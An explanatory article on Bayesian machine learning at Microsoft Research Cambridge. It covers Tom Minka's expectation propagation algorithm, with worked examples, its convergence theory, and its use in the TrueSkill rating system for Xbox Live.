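# Bayesian machine learning at Microsoft Research Cambridge and Tom Minka's expectation propagation

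## The Cambridge laboratory and its Bayesian approach to machine learning

Microsoft Research Cambridge is a computer science laboratory in Cambridge, England, which Microsoft opened in 1997 as its first research laboratory outside the United States. Much of its machine learning research has been Bayesian. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over all the possible values of each unknown quantity and update it by the rules of probability as data arrive, whereas other methods look for the single best value. The exact calculations are usually too large to carry out, so researchers at the laboratory have worked extensively on approximating them. Their best-known approximation method is expectation propagation (EP), an algorithm that replaces the difficult parts of a probability calculation with simpler ones and refines the replacements until they are consistent with one another. Tom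 Minka invented EP before moving from the United States to join the laboratory.

### The laboratory and its researchers

Microsoft confirmed its choice of Cambridge in June 1997. Roger Needham, a pro-vice-chancellor of the university who had run its Computer Laboratory for many years, was to head the £50 million centre, Times Higher Education reported in *Cambridge Gates open* (1997). The centre began work in July with three researchers and had 75 by April 2003, according to Microsoft (2003).

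Christopher Bishop was among the first to join. He had trained as a theoretical physicist and worked on nuclear fusion, where he began using neural networks in experiments, before taking a chair at Aston University in Birmingham. In 1997 he was on sabbatical in Cambridge, running a six-month programme on neural networks and machine learning at the Isaac Newton Institute. (In Microsoft's *60 seconds with … Cambridge Research Lab Director Chris Bishop*, he recalls that the programme began on 1 July, the day Microsoft announced the laboratory. The newspaper report is dated 20 June, so he is probably remembering the opening.) A company laboratory beside the university was controversial among academics, and Needham had to establish its scholarly standing quickly. Scientific Computing World's profile of Bishop, *Teaching computers to think and play games*, gives this as the background to the senior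 post that Needham offered him. Bishop could publish as freely as at a university and did not have to apply for grants. According to Microsoft Research's *Christopher Bishop*, he later led the Machine Learning and Perception group, ran the whole laboratory from 2015 to 2022, and then founded the company's AI for Science team.

Ralf Herbrich joined the laboratory as a postdoctoral researcher in 2000, straight after his doctorate at the Technical University of Berlin. His *CV Ralf Herbrich* lists him at Microsoft until 2011, when he left for Facebook; SAP's *Prof. Dr. Ralf Herbrich* dates his departure from the research laboratory to 2009. Thore Graepel, who took his doctorate at the same university, followed in 2003, according to his *About me*. The two had already worked together on the Bayes point machine, a classifier that approximates the average of all the classifiers consistent with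 the data. Graepel moved to the AI company DeepMind in 2015 and later worked at the biotechnology company Altos Labs. He had returned to DeepMind by October 2025, when the Cooperative AI Foundation announced his appointment in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (2025).

Minka devised EP at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), before he joined the Cambridge laboratory, and set it out in his doctoral thesis, *A family of algorithms for approximate Bayesian inference* (Minka, 2001). He published a short version at a conference the same year, by which time he was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His old MIT page, *Tom Minka*, lists courses he taught at Carnegie Mellon from spring 2001 to autumn 2003, and his Microsoft technical reports start in 2004, so he must have reached Cambridge at the end of 2003 or during 2004. His work was already linked to the laboratory's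 before he arrived, because his thesis used EP, among other things, to train Bayes point machines.

John Winn came from the university's Cavendish Laboratory, where Bishop and the physicist David MacKay supervised his doctorate, as he notes in *John Winn*. While working with Bishop, he helped write a program that let users draw a probabilistic model on screen and then generated the code to run it. By 2005 he was writing papers with Minka. Winn and Minka are still at the Microsoft laboratory as Senior Principal Researchers, and Microsoft Research's *Infer.NET* lists both among the people behind the software library of that name, which automates Bayesian inference.

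### Curve fitting with and without a posterior

Bishop explained the Bayesian approach most fully in a textbook he wrote at the laboratory, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (Bishop, 2006). It opens with the problem of recovering a sine curve by fitting a polynomial to ten points from one cycle, with random noise added to their heights.

The usual method, least squares, picks the coefficients that minimize the total squared distance between curve and points. A third-order polynomial (one with terms up to x³) comes out close to the sine wave. A ninth-order polynomial has ten coefficients, one for each point, so it can pass through every point exactly, but it swings wildly between them. Its largest coefficient is over a million in size, compared with about 25 for the third-order fit. It has fitted the noise, which is called *overfitting*. The ninth-order polynomial would do well with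 a hundred points, but Bishop found it unsatisfying to choose a model's complexity based on the amount of data available rather than on the problem itself.

A Bayesian treatment needs two probability distributions to start from. The *prior*, p(w), gives the probability of each setting of the coefficients w before the data are taken into account. Bishop uses a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero with variance 1/α, which makes huge coefficients improbable. The *likelihood*, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed data D if the coefficients were w; here each point sits at the height of the curve plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/β. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution over coefficients once the data are in:

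p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Anyone who takes only the peak of the posterior gains little. The peak is the same as least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, an old remedy for overfitting. What is new comes from using the whole distribution. To predict the height of the curve at a new position x, one averages over every possible curve, weighting each by its posterior probability. In this example the average has an exact formula, and the variance of the prediction splits into two terms:

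s²(x) = 1/β + φ(x)ᵀ S φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of powers 1, x, x² and so on, and S is the covariance matrix of the posterior, which measures how uncertain the coefficients remain given the data. The first term is the noise, which no amount of data will remove. The second comes from uncertainty about the coefficients. It shrinks as data points accumulate and is large where there are few of them. Someone deciding whether to collect more data therefore needs the second term, which a single fitted curve does not supply. Bishop applies the formula to the ninth-order polynomial that overfitted badly, with α at 0.005 and a noise level of 0.3. The average curve now follows the sine wave without the swings.

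The remaining quantity in Bayes' rule, p(D), is the *evidence*, the probability of the observed data under the model after averaging over the possible values of its coefficients.

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

Within one model it only makes the posterior add up to one. Between models it is a score. Suppose that a model has M coefficients, and that the data narrow the plausible range of each from a prior width to a smaller posterior width. Then, roughly,

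ln p(D) ≈ ln p(D | best w) + M ln(posterior width / prior width)

The first term rises as the fit improves. The second term is negative, because the posterior is narrower than the prior, and it becomes more negative with each added coefficient. It penalizes a flexible model for spreading its probability over many data sets that did not occur.

On the sine data, the evidence rises from the constant model to the straight line, then falls slightly at the second order because a quadratic term hardly improves the fit. It peaks at the third order and declines from there. The error on fresh test points is nearly flat from the third order to the eighth, so a test set would give little reason to prefer one of these models to another. Bishop warns that the evidence depends heavily on the prior, even on its far tails, and that the comparison can mislead if none of the models is close to the truth. He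 advises keeping some test data back.

### Factor graphs and belief propagation

The polynomial has at most ten unknowns, and they share one convenient Gaussian distribution. A realistic model may have millions of unknowns of different kinds. Such models are manageable because each unknown usually depends directly on only a few others. A *factor graph* is a diagram of these dependencies that shows a joint probability distribution as a product of functions, called factors. Each variable is a circle, each factor is a square, and a line joins each factor to every variable it involves.

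The simplest interesting case is a chain of N variables, each of which can be in any of K states, with a factor between each neighbouring pair:

p(x₁, …, x_N) ∝ f₁(x₁, x₂) f₂(x₂, x₃) … f_{N−1}(x_{N−1}, x_N)

Suppose the aim is the distribution of the last variable alone. The direct way is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of the others, and the whole chain has K^N combinations. With 20 variables of 10 states each, that is 10²⁰. But x₁ appears in only one factor. The sum over x₁ can therefore come first, on its own:

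m₂(x₂) = Σ f₁(x₁, x₂), summing over x₁

The result is a list of K numbers, one for each state of x₂, and it holds everything about x₁ that the rest of the chain needs. It is called a *message*. Multiplying it by the next factor and summing over x₂ gives the message to x₃, and so on down the line:

m₃(x₃) = Σ f₂(x₂, x₃) m₂(x₂), summing over x₂

Each of the N − 1 steps takes about K² multiplications, so the total number of operations is of order N × K², or about 2,000 for the chain of 20. A second sweep in the opposite direction roughly doubles the work. Multiplying the two incoming messages at each variable and rescaling the result then gives the distribution of every variable in the chain.

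This procedure is *belief propagation*. It gives exact answers on any graph without loops, including branching ones. Several older algorithms are special cases, such as the Kalman filter of 1960, which tracks a moving object by sending messages along a chain in time. These messages are Gaussian, so each needs only a mean and a variance (or their equivalents in several dimensions). The Apollo guidance system used this kind of filtering, which let Bishop joke in his interview with Microsoft that machine learning is literally rocket science.

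Exact inference nevertheless fails for most models of practical interest, for two reasons. The first is that many graphs contain loops. A message can travel round a loop and return to the variable it started from, so that the same information is counted twice. Merging variables into clusters removes the loops, but the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster. The alternative is to run belief propagation despite the loops, though it may then fail to converge or converge to wrong answers. Sometimes it works very well. In 1998, Robert McEliece, MacKay and Jung-Fu Cheng showed that decoders for turbo codes, a powerful family of error-correcting codes, run belief propagation on a graph with loops.

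The second reason is that some integrals have no closed form. For continuous variables the sums become integrals, which stay easy only while every message keeps a simple form. A Gaussian multiplied by a Gaussian is again a Gaussian. But a Gaussian multiplied by the S-shaped curve that a classifier uses for the probability of a "yes" is not a standard distribution, and after many such observations there is in general no formula even for the mean of the product. In other models the messages have a formula, but it grows without limit. If each measurement could have come from either of two sources, every new one doubles the number of Gaussians needed to describe the posterior, so thirty measurements require more than a billion. In the polynomial example, the full average has a closed form only because Bishop fixes α and β in advance instead of treating them as unknown.

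### Bishop's three ingredients

In *A New Framework for Machine Learning* (Bishop, 2008), which he presented at a congress in Hong Kong, Bishop described a framework that had emerged over the previous five years. It had three cornerstones: a Bayesian viewpoint, graphical models (such as factor graphs) to represent complex distributions, and fast deterministic inference algorithms. For inference he named EP and variational Bayes, an alternative approximation that he had worked on with Winn. Both pass local messages on the graph, so the graph that represents a model's assumptions also shows how the computation is organized. His large-scale example was TrueSkill, which rates players on Microsoft's Xbox Live gaming service.

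Part of Bishop's argument was against *point estimates*, methods that end with a single value for each unknown. The curve-fitting example illustrates most of this argument. Averaging over the unknowns guards against overfitting and gives the prediction a measure of uncertainty. Models can also be compared by their evidence using all the data, without training each one many times on different subsets. The Bayesian approach also suits services that collect data continuously, because the posterior after one observation can serve as the prior for the next.

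Statisticians had known these advantages for decades, but the difficulty of computation had held Bayesian methods back. The standard solution was sampling, or Monte Carlo, which draws many random settings of the unknowns from the posterior and averages over them. Bishop writes in his textbook that sampling is very flexible but computationally intensive, and mainly used on small problems. Deterministic approximations such as EP and variational Bayes were fast enough for large problems, but he also acknowledges their drawback. A sampler generally gets closer to the exact answer the longer it runs, whereas EP and variational Bayes settle on an approximation whose error remains however long they run. Bishop called the two approaches complementary, and later work supports him. Minka, for example, co-wrote *Scalable Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Trojan, Myshkov and colleagues,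 2026), which relies on sampling.

A more basic objection from critics of Bayesian methods is that people often choose priors for mathematical convenience and not because they believe them. Bishop agrees that a poor prior can produce poor results with high confidence. His answer was to make the assumptions explicit. The slides for a Royal Society talk, *Model-based Machine Learning* (Bishop, 2012), repeat the three ingredients and contrast the traditional practitioner, who asks how to map a problem onto a standard algorithm, with the model-based one, who asks "what is the model that represents my problem?" and leaves the inference to general software. The model-based approach makes the assumptions easier to inspect, though no more likely to be true. It also requires an inference algorithm that is fast and accurate on whatever model the user writes down. Minka claimed on his Microsoft home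 page, *Tom Minka*, that EP delivers the benefits of Bayesian inference at "a typically small additional cost over non-Bayesian methods".

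## Expectation propagation: how it works and how well

EP grew out of assumed-density filtering (ADF), a method that needs less computation and that researchers in control theory, statistics and artificial intelligence had developed independently. ADF processes the data one item at a time. After each item it applies Bayes' rule exactly, then replaces the resulting posterior with a simple distribution, usually the Gaussian with the same mean and variance. This replacement is an example of *moment matching*. The simple distribution then becomes the prior for the next item, so the description of the posterior never gets larger.

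However, Minka pointed out in his thesis that ADF loses whatever the Gaussian leaves out after an early item, even if a later item shows that it mattered. The resulting posterior also depends on the order of the data. Minka ran ADF on one data set in three random orders and got three different posteriors. Sorted data gave especially bad results, because the approximation had already narrowed around one region by the time points from elsewhere arrived.

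### The clutter problem

Minka's main test case was the clutter problem, in which some measurements are unrelated to the quantity of interest, θ. In a one-dimensional version, each observation is equally likely to be signal or clutter. Signal comes from a Gaussian centred on θ with variance 1, and clutter from a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 10. The prior on θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 100. Because each observation could be either signal or clutter, the exact posterior after n observations is a mixture of 2ⁿ Gaussians.

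Suppose that the current approximation has mean m and variance v, and that a new observation x arrives. Write N(x; a, b) for the height at x of a Gaussian with mean a and variance b. The probability that x is signal is

r = N(x; m, v + 1) / [N(x; m, v + 1) + N(x; 0, 10)]

and matching moments gives

new m = m + r v (x − m) / (v + 1)

new v = v − r v² / (v + 1) + r(1 − r) v² (x − m)² / (v + 1)²

The mean moves towards x in proportion to r. The variance falls because x carries information, then rises a little because it is uncertain whether x was signal.

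Suppose ADF processes an observation of 2 and then one of 3. The first has a 0.27 probability of being signal, and the posterior after it has mean 0.54 and variance 73.7. The second has a probability of 0.36, which brings the mean to 1.40 and the variance to 49.2. Processing the 3 first gives a mean of 1.28 and a variance of 48.8. Two observations close together are also each more likely to be signal, so the 2 should get more weight once the 3 has arrived, but ADF cannot go back and adjust it.

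### The EP loop

Minka found another way to describe a step of assumed-density filtering (ADF). Each step turns an old Gaussian into a new one. Dividing the new Gaussian by the old one gives a function of Gaussian form that approximates the factor the observation contributed. Expectation propagation (EP) stores these approximate factors, so it can revise any of them later, in any order.

The posterior is a product of the prior f₀ and one factor fᵢ for each observation:

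p(θ | D) ∝ f₀(θ) f₁(θ) … fₙ(θ)

EP approximates it by a matching product:

q(θ) ∝ g₀(θ) g₁(θ) … gₙ(θ)

A Gaussian prior needs no approximation, so g₀ = f₀. The other approximate factors start as the constant 1. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Choose an observation i and divide q by gᵢ. The result, known as the cavity distribution, summarizes everything except that observation.
2. Multiply the cavity distribution by the true factor fᵢ.
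3. Find the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as this product. It becomes the new q.
4. Divide the new q by the cavity distribution to get the new gᵢ.
5. Move to another observation, and continue until the approximate factors stop changing.

The divisions are easy. Multiplying two Gaussians adds their values of 1/v and of m/v, so dividing them subtracts those values.

The first pass through the data is the same as ADF. In the example, it leaves the observation 2 with an approximate factor of mean 2.06 and variance 280, which is nearly flat. Removing that factor from q gives a cavity distribution with mean 1.26 and variance 59.7. Under this distribution, the 2 has a probability of 0.33 of being signal, up from 0.27, and the posterior moves to a mean of 1.50 and a variance of 40.4. Revisiting the 3 completes the second pass and gives a mean of 1.69 and a variance of 35.4.

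With only two observations, the exact answer is easy to compute: a mean of 1.63 and a variance of 36.8. The second pass has removed most of ADF's error, but a third overshoots, giving a mean of 1.81 and a variance of 30.2. The exact posterior is a narrow bump near 2.5 on top of a very wide one, which covers the 35% chance that both observations are clutter, and no single Gaussian resembles that shape. Further passes make the approximate factors more consistent with one another but don't necessarily bring q closer to the exact posterior. EP does better with more data, when the posterior is closer to a Gaussian. Minka found that four or five passes were typically enough, so EP takes a few times as much computation as ADF.

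### KL divergence in two directions

Moment matching is also the solution to an optimization problem. The KL divergence from p to q is

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(θ) log [p(θ) / q(θ)] dθ

and the Gaussian q that makes it smallest is the one with the mean and variance of p. This divergence becomes large wherever q gives little probability to values that p considers likely, so minimizing it favours a q wide enough to cover p. Variational Bayes minimizes KL(q‖p), which becomes large wherever q gives probability to values that p considers unlikely. Its approximations therefore tend to fit inside the posterior and come out too narrow.

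Variational Bayes has an advantage in return. For any q,

log p(D) = ∫ q(θ) log [p(D, θ) / q(θ)] dθ + KL(q‖p)

where p in the last term is the posterior. A KL divergence is never negative, so the integral is a lower bound on the log evidence, and raising the bound brings q closer to the posterior. EP has no equivalent. Minimizing KL(p‖q) for the whole posterior would require the very averages that nobody can compute, so EP minimizes it for one true factor at a time, in the context of the approximations to the others. The result is generally not the Gaussian that minimizes the overall divergence, as Ng, Yu and Bondell (2025), in *Expectation-propagation for Bayesian empirical likelihood inference*, point out.

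Even so, the approximation can be close. *An introduction to Expectation Propagation* (Minka, 2015) gives figures for one clutter data set, including some for Laplace's method, which places a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior and sets its width from the curvature there.

| Method | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.649 | 0.360 |
| EP | 1.645 | 0.311 |
| Laplace's method | 1.619 | 0.235 |
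| Variational Bayes | 1.618 | 0.171 |

All three approximations are overconfident. EP's variance is about 14% too small, and that of variational Bayes is less than half the correct value.

### Belief propagation and the physicists' version

EP does not require q to be Gaussian. Suppose q treats all the variables as independent, q(x) = q₁(x₁) q₂(x₂) … q_K(x_K), and lets each part have any shape. Matching then gives each variable the distribution it has after the true factor goes back in. Each approximate factor splits into one function per variable, and these functions are the messages of belief propagation. Belief propagation on a graph with loops is therefore a special case of EP.

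In this form EP has the same strengths and failings as belief propagation. The connection also suggested improvements to belief propagation. Messages can carry just a mean and a variance when the full distribution would be unwieldy, and q can keep some of the dependencies between variables. In an example in Minka's thesis with six variables and seven links, keeping a chain of five links in q made the results exact all along the chain, although he did not expect this in general.

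Manfred Opper and Ole Winther had already derived an equivalent algorithm for classification from statistical physics, and published it in 2000. Minka acknowledged this and showed that the two methods have the same solutions when q is Gaussian. His updates tended to be faster, needed no step size, and also produced an estimate of the evidence. Recent papers on EP, including one by Ng and colleagues, cite both works as its origin.

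### The experiments of 2001

In *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Minka (2001) compared EP with four other methods on the clutter problem, with θ equal to 2 and half the data clutter. The four were Laplace's method, variational Bayes, importance sampling and Gibbs sampling. Importance sampling drew values of θ from the prior and weighted them by how well they fit the data. Gibbs sampling alternated between sampling which points were clutter and sampling a new θ. Minka measured computation in arithmetic operations, and accuracy by the error in the posterior mean and in the evidence.

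EP was the most accurate for the amount of computation it used, with both 20 and 200 points. In well-behaved cases, according to the thesis, its error was about a tenth of that of Laplace's method, the next best, and it needed slightly more computation. ADF, which is EP's first pass, did worse than both Laplace's method and variational Bayes, so the improvement came from the later passes. The methods that fit a Gaussian all became much more accurate with the extra data because the posterior became more Gaussian, which did not benefit the samplers. These results come from a typical run at each size, on a problem with one unknown. Minka warned against reading much into the exact shape of the curves, since the data and their order can affect how, or whether, EP converges.

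Minka's larger test of EP was the Bayes point machine, a linear classifier. A linear classifier assigns a point x to one of two classes by the sign of wᵀx, where w is a list of weights. Many settings of w may separate the training data perfectly, and the Bayes point machine uses their average to approximate a vote among them all. EP estimates that average as the mean of a Gaussian posterior over w. The support vector machine (SVM), a leading classifier at the time, instead picks the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes.

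Minka randomly split each of four standard data sets 40 times, training on 60% of the records and testing on the rest. He also trained the Bayes point machine with the billiard algorithm, a sampler that bounces an imaginary ball around the region of classifiers that make no errors on the training data. The table gives the average proportion of test errors, plus or minus two standard deviations across the splits.

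| Data set | EP | Billiard | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.203 ± 0.069 | 0.207 ± 0.069 | 0.232 ± 0.069 |
| Thyroid | 0.037 ± 0.037 | 0.037 ± 0.038 | 0.053 ± 0.035 |
| Ionosphere | 0.099 ± 0.057 | 0.113 ± 0.064 | 0.115 ± 0.066 |
| Sonar | 0.140 ± 0.077 | 0.147 ± 0.072 | 0.129 ± 0.075 |

The spreads are wide enough for either method to win on a single split. Averages over 40 splits are steadier, and Minka put the probability that EP was really better at 99% for every data set except sonar, where the SVM won. But the splits reuse the same few hundred records, so they are not 40 independent tests. Minka also ran every classifier with one kernel setting and no tolerance for training errors, and an SVM tuned for each data set might have matched EP. The comparison with the billiard algorithm is stronger evidence for EP as an inference method, because both estimate the same average. EP matched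 or beat the billiard algorithm on all four data sets with far less computation.

The thesis reports two weaknesses. With kernels, which allow curved boundaries, the running time grew as the cube of the number of training points. Minka estimated that his 2001 program would take an hour for 1,000 points and six weeks for 10,000. EP was also inaccurate on clustered data. When he repeated one point of a three-point problem ten times, the exact answer stayed the same, because repeating a constraint rules out nothing new. EP's boundary still moved away from the repeated point, because a redundant constraint can change the result through EP's Gaussian factors.

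### Convergence and the missing bound

The most common objection to EP is that it may never converge. An approximate factor can have a negative variance, which means that it curves upwards, and this is harmless as long as q as a whole remains a proper Gaussian. But if many factors have negative variances, removing one with a positive variance can leave a cavity distribution with a negative variance. This is not a valid distribution, so the algorithm breaks down. In other cases the factors oscillate indefinitely. When Minka forced all the variances to be positive, EP converged but its posteriors were less accurate, because the constraint effectively ignored some of the data.

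Minka proved that EP has at least one fixed point, a set of approximate factors that the loop leaves unchanged, if the true factors are bounded. There may be several, and the loop may not reach any of them. Minka argued that when EP fails to converge "it is for a good reason", namely that the chosen family of distributions fits the posterior badly, so the user should reconsider the family before looking for a better algorithm.

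Later work suggests that this is only partly right. Heskes and Zoeter (2002), in *Expectation Propagation for approximate inference in dynamic Bayesian networks*, studied systems that switch between several modes of behaviour. Ordinary EP worked well in many cases. Where it failed, their simulations suggested that a fixed point was still worth finding, so failure does not always mean that the approximation is poor. One remedy is damping, which moves each factor only part of the way to its new value. Another is a double-loop algorithm. EP's fixed points are the stationary points of an objective function, and the algorithm searches for one in a slower outer loop while repeatedly solving an easier problem in an inner loop.

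Double loops can guarantee convergence, but they require more computation. *Fast Convergent Algorithms for Expectation Propagation Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2010) describes Opper and Winther's version as computationally demanding because the inner loop needs frequent recalculation of the variances. *Distributed Bayesian Learning with Stochastic Natural-gradient Expectation Propagation and the Posterior Server* (2015) relates double loops to damping by showing that taking an outer step after every inner step gives an update close to damped EP. A newer difficulty is noise in the updates, which arises when the moments have no formula and the program must estimate them by sampling. *Fearless Stochasticity in Expectation Propagation* (2024) treats the updates as a form of gradient descent and derives two variants that tolerate far more noise.

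The lack of a lower bound is harder to remedy. EP's estimate of the evidence may be too high or too low, and nothing indicates which. Minka conceded that a bound gives a guarantee, but argued that it is often hard to obtain or useless. For example, the likelihood of the Bayes point machine is zero for any w that misclassifies a training point. A Gaussian is positive everywhere, so no Gaussian can be a lower bound on that likelihood, and variational Bayes fails. EP's estimate was still useful there for choosing between models. On artificial data with six relevant features and 14 irrelevant ones, Minka added features one at a time, and the estimated evidence was highest at six. Two standard criteria for SVMs, which should be lowest for the best set of features, did worse. One had only a local minimum at six features, and the other had only a local minimum at five.

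### What later work has proved

Minka's thesis ended with open questions, including whether EP could estimate its own error and whether its fixed points were unique. Most of the later theory concerns large data sets. Dehaene and Barthelmé (2015), in *Expectation Propagation in the large-data limit*, showed that in this limit EP behaves like Newton's method, which finds a peak from slopes and curvatures. If the posterior tends to a Gaussian as data accumulate, as it usually does, EP recovers that Gaussian.

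Dehaene and Barthelmé (2016), in *Bounding errors of Expectation-Propagation*, obtained error bounds for finite data. With n data points, the error in EP's posterior mean is at most of order 1/n², compared with 1/n for a Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak. The proof assumes that the logarithm of every factor curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, which they admit is rare in practice. The clutter problem violates this condition because each of its factors flattens out far from the observation. Even under this condition, the uniqueness of the fixed point remained unproved.

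Ng and colleagues extended the large-data result to a setting where the posterior is zero over an irregular region that depends on the data. Their model, Bayesian empirical likelihood, weights the observed points to satisfy chosen constraints and assumes no distribution for the data. EP's answer converges to the exact posterior as data accumulate, provided that it starts close enough to the result of Laplace's method. They also timed how long several methods took to reach a fixed standard of accuracy, and found that EP's advantage depended on the model. On a quantile regression, variational Bayes took 4.5 seconds, EP 18.1 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an efficient sampler, 27.1. On a harder model, EP took 34.9 seconds and the sampler 122.1, while variational Bayes did not reach the standard in the time recorded. Aliverti (2025), in *Approximate Bayesian inference for cumulative probit regression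 models*, found EP very accurate in most settings for regression on ordered categories, such as survey answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

The most direct analysis of mixtures such as the clutter problem is Hjort and Titterington's *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems* (2010), which became public only in 2026. They studied, without full rigour, the moment-matching step that EP shares with ADF, and found that its variance is correct in the limit of many observations. Even in that limit, the variance from variational Bayes is too small, because it equals the variance one would get if one knew which points were clutter. EP loses some of its advantage when the unknowns are the proportions of a mixture with more than two components, because the usual approximating family, the Dirichlet, has only one parameter per component,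 too few to match all the variances and covariances.

These results offer little help when the posterior has several separate peaks. Minka found such a case in 2001, in an unusual clutter data set of 20 points whose posterior had three peaks. Ordinary EP crashed. The version restricted to positive variances converged on a single peak, and Laplace's method and variational Bayes did even worse. The samplers had only slight difficulty. *Likelihood-free Posterior Density Learning for Uncertainty Quantification in Inference Problems* (2025) warns of the opposite failure, that EP tends to average over the peaks, which can put the centre of the approximation where the posterior has little probability.

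## TrueSkill and Infer.NET: the methods in use

Microsoft built TrueSkill to rate players and find them even matches on Xbox Live. The rating system that Arpad Elo developed for chess in 1959 gives each player a single number, and the winner of a game takes points from the loser. Online games caused two problems for this system. Many have more than two sides, and many are played between teams, although the matchmaker needs a rating for each individual. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2007) solved both problems by using a probabilistic model of a game and running EP on it.

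### The model of a game

TrueSkill stores two numbers for each player, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian distribution over the player's skill. The model makes four assumptions about how skill leads to a result:

- A player's performance in one game is their skill plus Gaussian noise of variance β².
- A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances.
- Teams finish in the order of their performances.
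- Two teams draw if their performances differ by no more than a margin ε.

The margin comes from how often games of that type end in a draw. For two equally skilled teams of n₁ and n₂ players,

P(draw) = 2Φ(ε / (β√(n₁ + n₂))) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. On the Xbox Live scale, where β is 25/6, a one-on-one game with 10% draws has a margin of about 0.74.

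Most of the resulting factor graph is easy to handle because sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian, but the factor for the result is an exception. If player 1 beats player 2, the difference d between their performances must be greater than zero. The exact message from this factor is a step function, 0 for negative values of d and 1 for positive ones. It has no finite mean or variance, so its moments can't be matched directly. Winn, in *A solution*, a chapter of his online book on model-based machine learning, shows that the usual EP update avoids this problem because it multiplies the step function by the Gaussian message coming the other way before matching moments.

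### One game between two new players

A new player on Xbox Live starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3. Suppose two new players meet, and ignore draws. Before the game, d has mean 0 and variance

c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂² = 34.7 + 69.4 + 69.4 = 173.6 (rounded)

Player 1 wins, which rules out the negative half of this distribution. The positive half has mean 10.5 and variance 63.1, and EP replaces it with the Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The estimate of d rises by 10.5, and the update divides this increase among its causes in proportion to their variances. Each player's skill accounts for 69.4/173.6, or 40%, and luck on the day accounts for the other 20%. The winner's mean therefore rises by 4.2 to 29.2, and the loser's falls to 20.8. Both standard deviations shrink from 8.3 to 7.2.

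In general, with t = (μ₁ − μ₂)/c, the winner's update is

new μ₁ = μ₁ + (σ₁²/c) v(t)

new σ₁² = σ₁² [1 − (σ₁²/c²) w(t)]

where v(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t), w(t) = v(t)(v(t) + t), and φ is the height of the standard Gaussian curve. The loser's mean falls by (σ₂²/c) v(t). Because v is small when the favourite wins and large after an upset, surprising results move the ratings most. Uncertain players also move further than well-known ones. In Winn's example, which uses a different scale, Jill has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 40, while Fred, whom the system knows well, has 100 and 5. If Jill wins, she rises to 140.1 and Fred loses about 0.3. If Fred wins, Jill drops to about 76, well below him, and he gains only 0.7.

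For a single two-player game, these means and variances are exact, and only the Gaussian shape is an approximation. Games with more players require several passes. If Jill beats Fred and Fred beats Steve, the approximation for the first result depends on the approximation for the second, and vice versa. EP sends messages between the two until the messages stop changing, even though the graph has no loops.

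Team results carry much less information about individuals. If two friends always play on the same side, TrueSkill cannot determine which is better, and it divides each gain or loss between them in proportion to the variance of each player's skill. Their ratings separate only when they also play with other people.

### Displayed ratings and matchmaking

Leaderboards show a cautious estimate of skill, μ − 3σ, so a lucky newcomer can't top the table after a few wins. A new player starts at 25 − 25 = 0, and the winner in the example above moves up to 7.6. In an example from Microsoft Research, a player with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5 has a score of 15 and ranks below a friend with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 2, who has a score of 22.

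The matchmaker looks for games that are likely to end in a draw. Its measure of quality for a pair of players is

q = √(2β²/c²) exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2c²)

which is close to 1 only if the means are similar and both players are well known. Two new players score 0.45. A new player and an established average player with a standard deviation of 1 score 0.57, so the system prefers that match. Two newcomers might turn out to be at opposite ends of the scale. Games with unpredictable results are also the most informative about skill, so fair matches help the ratings to settle.

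### From one game to the next

In principle every past game is relevant to every rating, because the value of a win depends on the opponent's other results. Winn considers a single factor graph of all games played but rejects it as infeasible with millions of new games a day. TrueSkill instead uses each game once and keeps only the updated Gaussians, so it runs EP within a game and assumed-density filtering between games. The order of the games therefore affects the ratings.

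The first version tested by players treated skill as fixed. Winn recounts in *Allowing the skills to vary* that some beta testers improved a lot, but their ratings stayed low. The fix was to add a little variance to each player's skill before every game. On Xbox Live, the added variance was (σ₀/100)², where σ₀ is the starting standard deviation. As a side effect, a strong player who beats much weaker opponents can go down in the rankings, because the expected win provides too little information to cancel the added variance.

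Herbrich, Minka and Graepel also planned a full EP analysis of historical chess games to rate the masters of different eras on one scale. This became TrueSkill Through Time, which uses later games to revise estimates of earlier skill. Its chess model gives each player a second unknown besides skill, the ability to force a draw, and both can change over time. *Chess Analysis*, a tutorial for the Infer.NET library, reproduces this model.

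### The Halo 2 beta test

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of results from the beta test of the Xbox game *Halo 2*, supplied by its developer, Bungie Studios. Elo has no rule for teams or for more than two sides, so they treated each such game as a set of duels and averaged the rating adjustments. The table gives the percentage of teams that each system put in the wrong order before the game. The last two columns give each system's error on the 20% of games that the other system rated most evenly matched.

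| Type of game | Elo, all games | TrueSkill, all games | Elo on TrueSkill's picks | TrueSkill on Elo's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head to head | 33.24 | 32.44 | 40.57 | 30.83 |
| Small teams (4 v 4) | 34.92 | 35.23 | 42.55 | 37.17 |
| Large teams (8 v 8) | 39.49 | 38.15 | 44.12 | 29.94 |
| Eight players, free for all | 32.14 | 30.82 | 38.30 | 35.64 |

On all games, the two systems' error rates are within 1.4 percentage points of each other, and TrueSkill is slightly worse for small teams. This measure is hard to interpret because even a perfect rating system would often be wrong about evenly matched games. The last two columns are more informative. In large-team games, Elo was wrong on 44.12% of the matches that TrueSkill picked as close, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. TrueSkill was wrong on 29.94% of Elo's picks, compared with 38.15% of all games, so many of the games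 that Elo considered even had a clear favourite. Because these two columns cover different games, they show which system was better at finding close matches, but they don't compare the systems' accuracy on the same matches. The improvised version of Elo was also a weak baseline for the team games.

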